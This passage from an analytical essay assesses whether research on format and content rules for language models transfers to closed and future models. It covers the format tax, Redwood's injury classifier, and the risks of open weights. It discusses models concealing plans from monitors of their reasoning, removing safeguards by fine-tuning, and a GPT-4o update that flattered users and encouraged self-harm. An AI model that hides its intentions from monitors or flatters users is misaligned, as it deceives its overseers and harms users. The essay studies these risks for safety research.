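Some results do not depend on how capable a model is. An exact mask blocks invalid tokens in any model that generates text one token at a time, and the proof showing when masking distorts the choice between valid answers applies to all such models. Measured rates and losses may not hold for other models.

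The format tax is the clearest warning that findings from this work may not stay useful. Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested did not show it when the prompt only requested a format, and they conclude that open-weight models have yet to close this gap. If so, a careful study of the tax on public models describes a temporary weakness.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes this. It reports that a strong closed model, Opus 4.7, lost 5.3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and argues that closed models appear immune only when the test is too easy for them. A control prompt gave the same information as the format request in ordinary prose, so the length or detail of the instructions should not explain the loss.

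Question difficulty alone does not explain Lee and colleagues' results well. The three newer closed models got only 58% to 68% of the graduate-level science questions right when answering freely, so the questions were not easy. Yet requesting a format changed their average scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a 5.3-point difference could be fewer than two problems unless the test covered several years or repeated each problem many times. Lee and colleagues tested only small or fast closed models, and a larger model could behave differently. The tax is clearly smaller in recent closed models, but it may not have disappeared.

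The loss of content under trivial bans is some evidence that safety research can reuse this work, because it also appeared in a closed model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's answers became less comprehensive under every ban they report individually for that model.

| Ban | Change in GPT-4o mini's rating |
|---|---|
| Commas | −42.1% |
| Semicolons | −32.6% |
| The word "the" | −32.0% |
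| Colons | −30.4% |
| Lists | −15.4% |

The model's average answer shrank from 472 words to 216. The semicolon result is especially odd, since a writer can nearly always use a full stop instead. The model seems to have reacted more to the ban itself than to the loss of a punctuation mark. The open-weight models showed a similar pattern, so this weakness is not specific to them.

However, GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and GPT-5 nano, the closed model that still showed the format tax, was the oldest of the four Lee and colleagues tested. Developers may have trained both weaknesses away since then. The ban experiment was small, so repeating it on a few current closed models would take little work and would answer much of the question.

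Tests with many rules give better evidence of transfer. In Eliav's essays, Claude Sonnet 5 started well ahead of Qwen 35B but declined in much the same way as the number of rules grew. Someone who had studied only Qwen would have correctly predicted the pattern of Claude's decline, but not its level of performance.

The difference between open and closed models may also matter less than the difference between small and large ones. In a consensus document on research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. But most experiments on format and steering used small models, which are much further behind. Researchers with enough computing power could close a good part of that gap by repeating the experiments on the largest open-weight models.

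Experiments are less helpful for systems well beyond today's. Cotra saw no particular reason for a technique that had worked across several subjects and levels of ability to fail once models became slightly better than the best people. Yudkowsky replied that such a technique might depend on conditions that had held during the experiment, such as the model not yet being able to predict human psychology in detail, or training having applied little pressure to exploit mistakes. Researchers should list these conditions. In nearly all work on formats and forbidden words, one of them is that the model has no reason to look for a way around the checker.

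### What later work has reused

Buck Shlegeris, who helped start the injury project, said in 2021 that its process would probably not carry over to the problems that mattered but would still be a useful step. He thought that people trying to trick a classifier by hand could not secure a superhuman model, but could answer basic questions about adversarial training before anyone tried more advanced versions. He also thought AI companies might adopt a safety technique more readily if someone had already solved its practical problems on a small scale.

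A year later, Redwood Research judged that the project had been a valuable learning experience but had produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped. The project was not a clear negative result either, because avoidable mistakes could explain its failure. The team also apologised for the tone of its first announcement, which had made the project sound more successful than it was.

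In the later podcast, Shlegeris was blunter and called the project "quite unimpactful". He asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether the injury paper had helped with the company's work on constitutional classifiers, and Perez said it had not had much influence. That work was the obvious candidate for work that built on the paper, because it also trains a second model to catch forbidden content and uses people to attack it.

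Other researchers later faced nearly the same problem, which suggests that Redwood Research had chosen a realistic problem and supports the second premise. But they solved it largely without Redwood's earlier work, which counts against the fourth premise. Many developers now publish guards that resemble the injury classifier, but the resemblance does not show that anyone built on it.

Reuse may be more common in the wider field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers of closed models frequently adopting techniques and safety practices from open-weight models, and closed models influencing open-weight ones in turn. This claim covers the whole field and does not identify which work on rules or formats anyone adopted.

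A project can teach useful lessons even when no later work builds directly on its method. In the injury project, Redwood Research noticed that any method for finding outputs likely to confuse a classifier could also run during normal use to improve the classifier. For example, disagreement between two classifiers can identify examples worth labelling, but an operator could also just use both classifiers. A separate search for mistakes is therefore most useful when the method is too slow or expensive to run on every output.

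Another lesson is that the choice of test cases affects what a quality test measures. Redwood Research pointed out that very little fiction consists of fight scenes, so a test on random excerpts mostly measures how well a filter does where avoiding injuries is easy. Testing only on stories that originally continued with an injury would be different and harder. The same choice of test cases arises with any content rule.

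Shlegeris also concluded that the team should have started with a project of about a month, published earlier, and expected its first paper to be weak. The team had felt pressure to appear competent while competing with Anthropic for staff, and Shlegeris regretted letting this affect how the team presented its work. These lessons apply well beyond language models, and other researchers can easily use them.

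After the injury project, Redwood Research moved to simple tasks that a program could check, because these gave results much faster than human labelling. The team wanted to know whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs retraining during adversarial training. It expected the answers to transfer imperfectly but hoped they would give researchers a better starting point. The best argument for using arbitrary rules is probably that they make it practical to repeat an experiment many times.

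Constrained decoding has many users, mainly software developers who want output that programs can read. It could also be used for safety, since a grammar that lists an agent's permitted tools prevents the agent from writing a valid call to any other. However, ordinary access controls can impose the same restriction outside the model, and neither method stops the agent from using a permitted tool for a harmful purpose.

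Tests of whether models follow rules could also help researchers judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Greenblatt notes that this reasoning is currently broadly readable, and that models often cannot solve a hard problem without revealing that they are working on it. People can monitor the reasoning for bad intentions only while models have limited control over what appears in it. To test that control, a researcher could tell a model to avoid a certain word in its reasoning and have a program check for the word, as IFEval does for answers. High compliance would be a warning here, though it is usually the goal, because a model that can keep a word out of its reasoning on request might also be able to conceal a plan.

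### Removable rules and other costs

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its rules. Casper and colleagues say that such a user can trivially switch off filters, and report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights, so developers can only hope to make removal take more work.

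Publishing weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, as people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by deleting dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that others had reversed such "unlearning" by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Keeping the dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, and Bengio and colleagues described it in 2026 as currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

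Filtering training data works better for some rules than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. The rule "nobody gets hurt" concerns a tendency. A model could hardly understand fiction, news or medicine without learning what injuries are, and once it knows what they are, it can describe them.

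Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. An operator who fine-tunes a model to produce better JSON should therefore retest its refusals afterwards.

Tse and colleagues think the risk of deliberate misuse with the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Smaller models are easier to alter but less capable.

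Most of these risks come from publishing the weights, and research on format and content rules usually starts with weights that are already public. The research adds risks when it makes models more obedient. A model that follows long instructions and always returns valid function calls is more useful to fraudsters as well as honest businesses. Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format can also weaken its refusals.

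The harm this research adds depends on what would happen without it. Companies want reliable structured output and pay for work on it, so one more study of JSON probably does little to help criminals or to advance safety. Cotra considered a similar objection to practising on existing models, that commercial developers would do the work anyway. Cotra replied that commercial projects tended either to solve one narrow application or to make models larger, and seldom looked for general ways to supervise models that knew more than their trainers. This defence is weak for fast grammar engines but stronger for experiments on why models break rules.

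Cotra also took seriously the risk that impressive demonstrations would attract more investment in powerful AI. This made Cotra somewhat less enthusiastic about the proposal, largely out of deference to people who worried more about that risk. Five years later, AI companies can attract investors without studies of forbidden words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by Tse and colleagues, considers that the benefits of releasing model weights in general may outweigh the added risk. For research on rules, the balance depends on who wants the rule. Better enforcement directly helps operators who set rules for their own models, but it does much less for a developer who wants strangers to follow its rules, because the strangers can read the same research.
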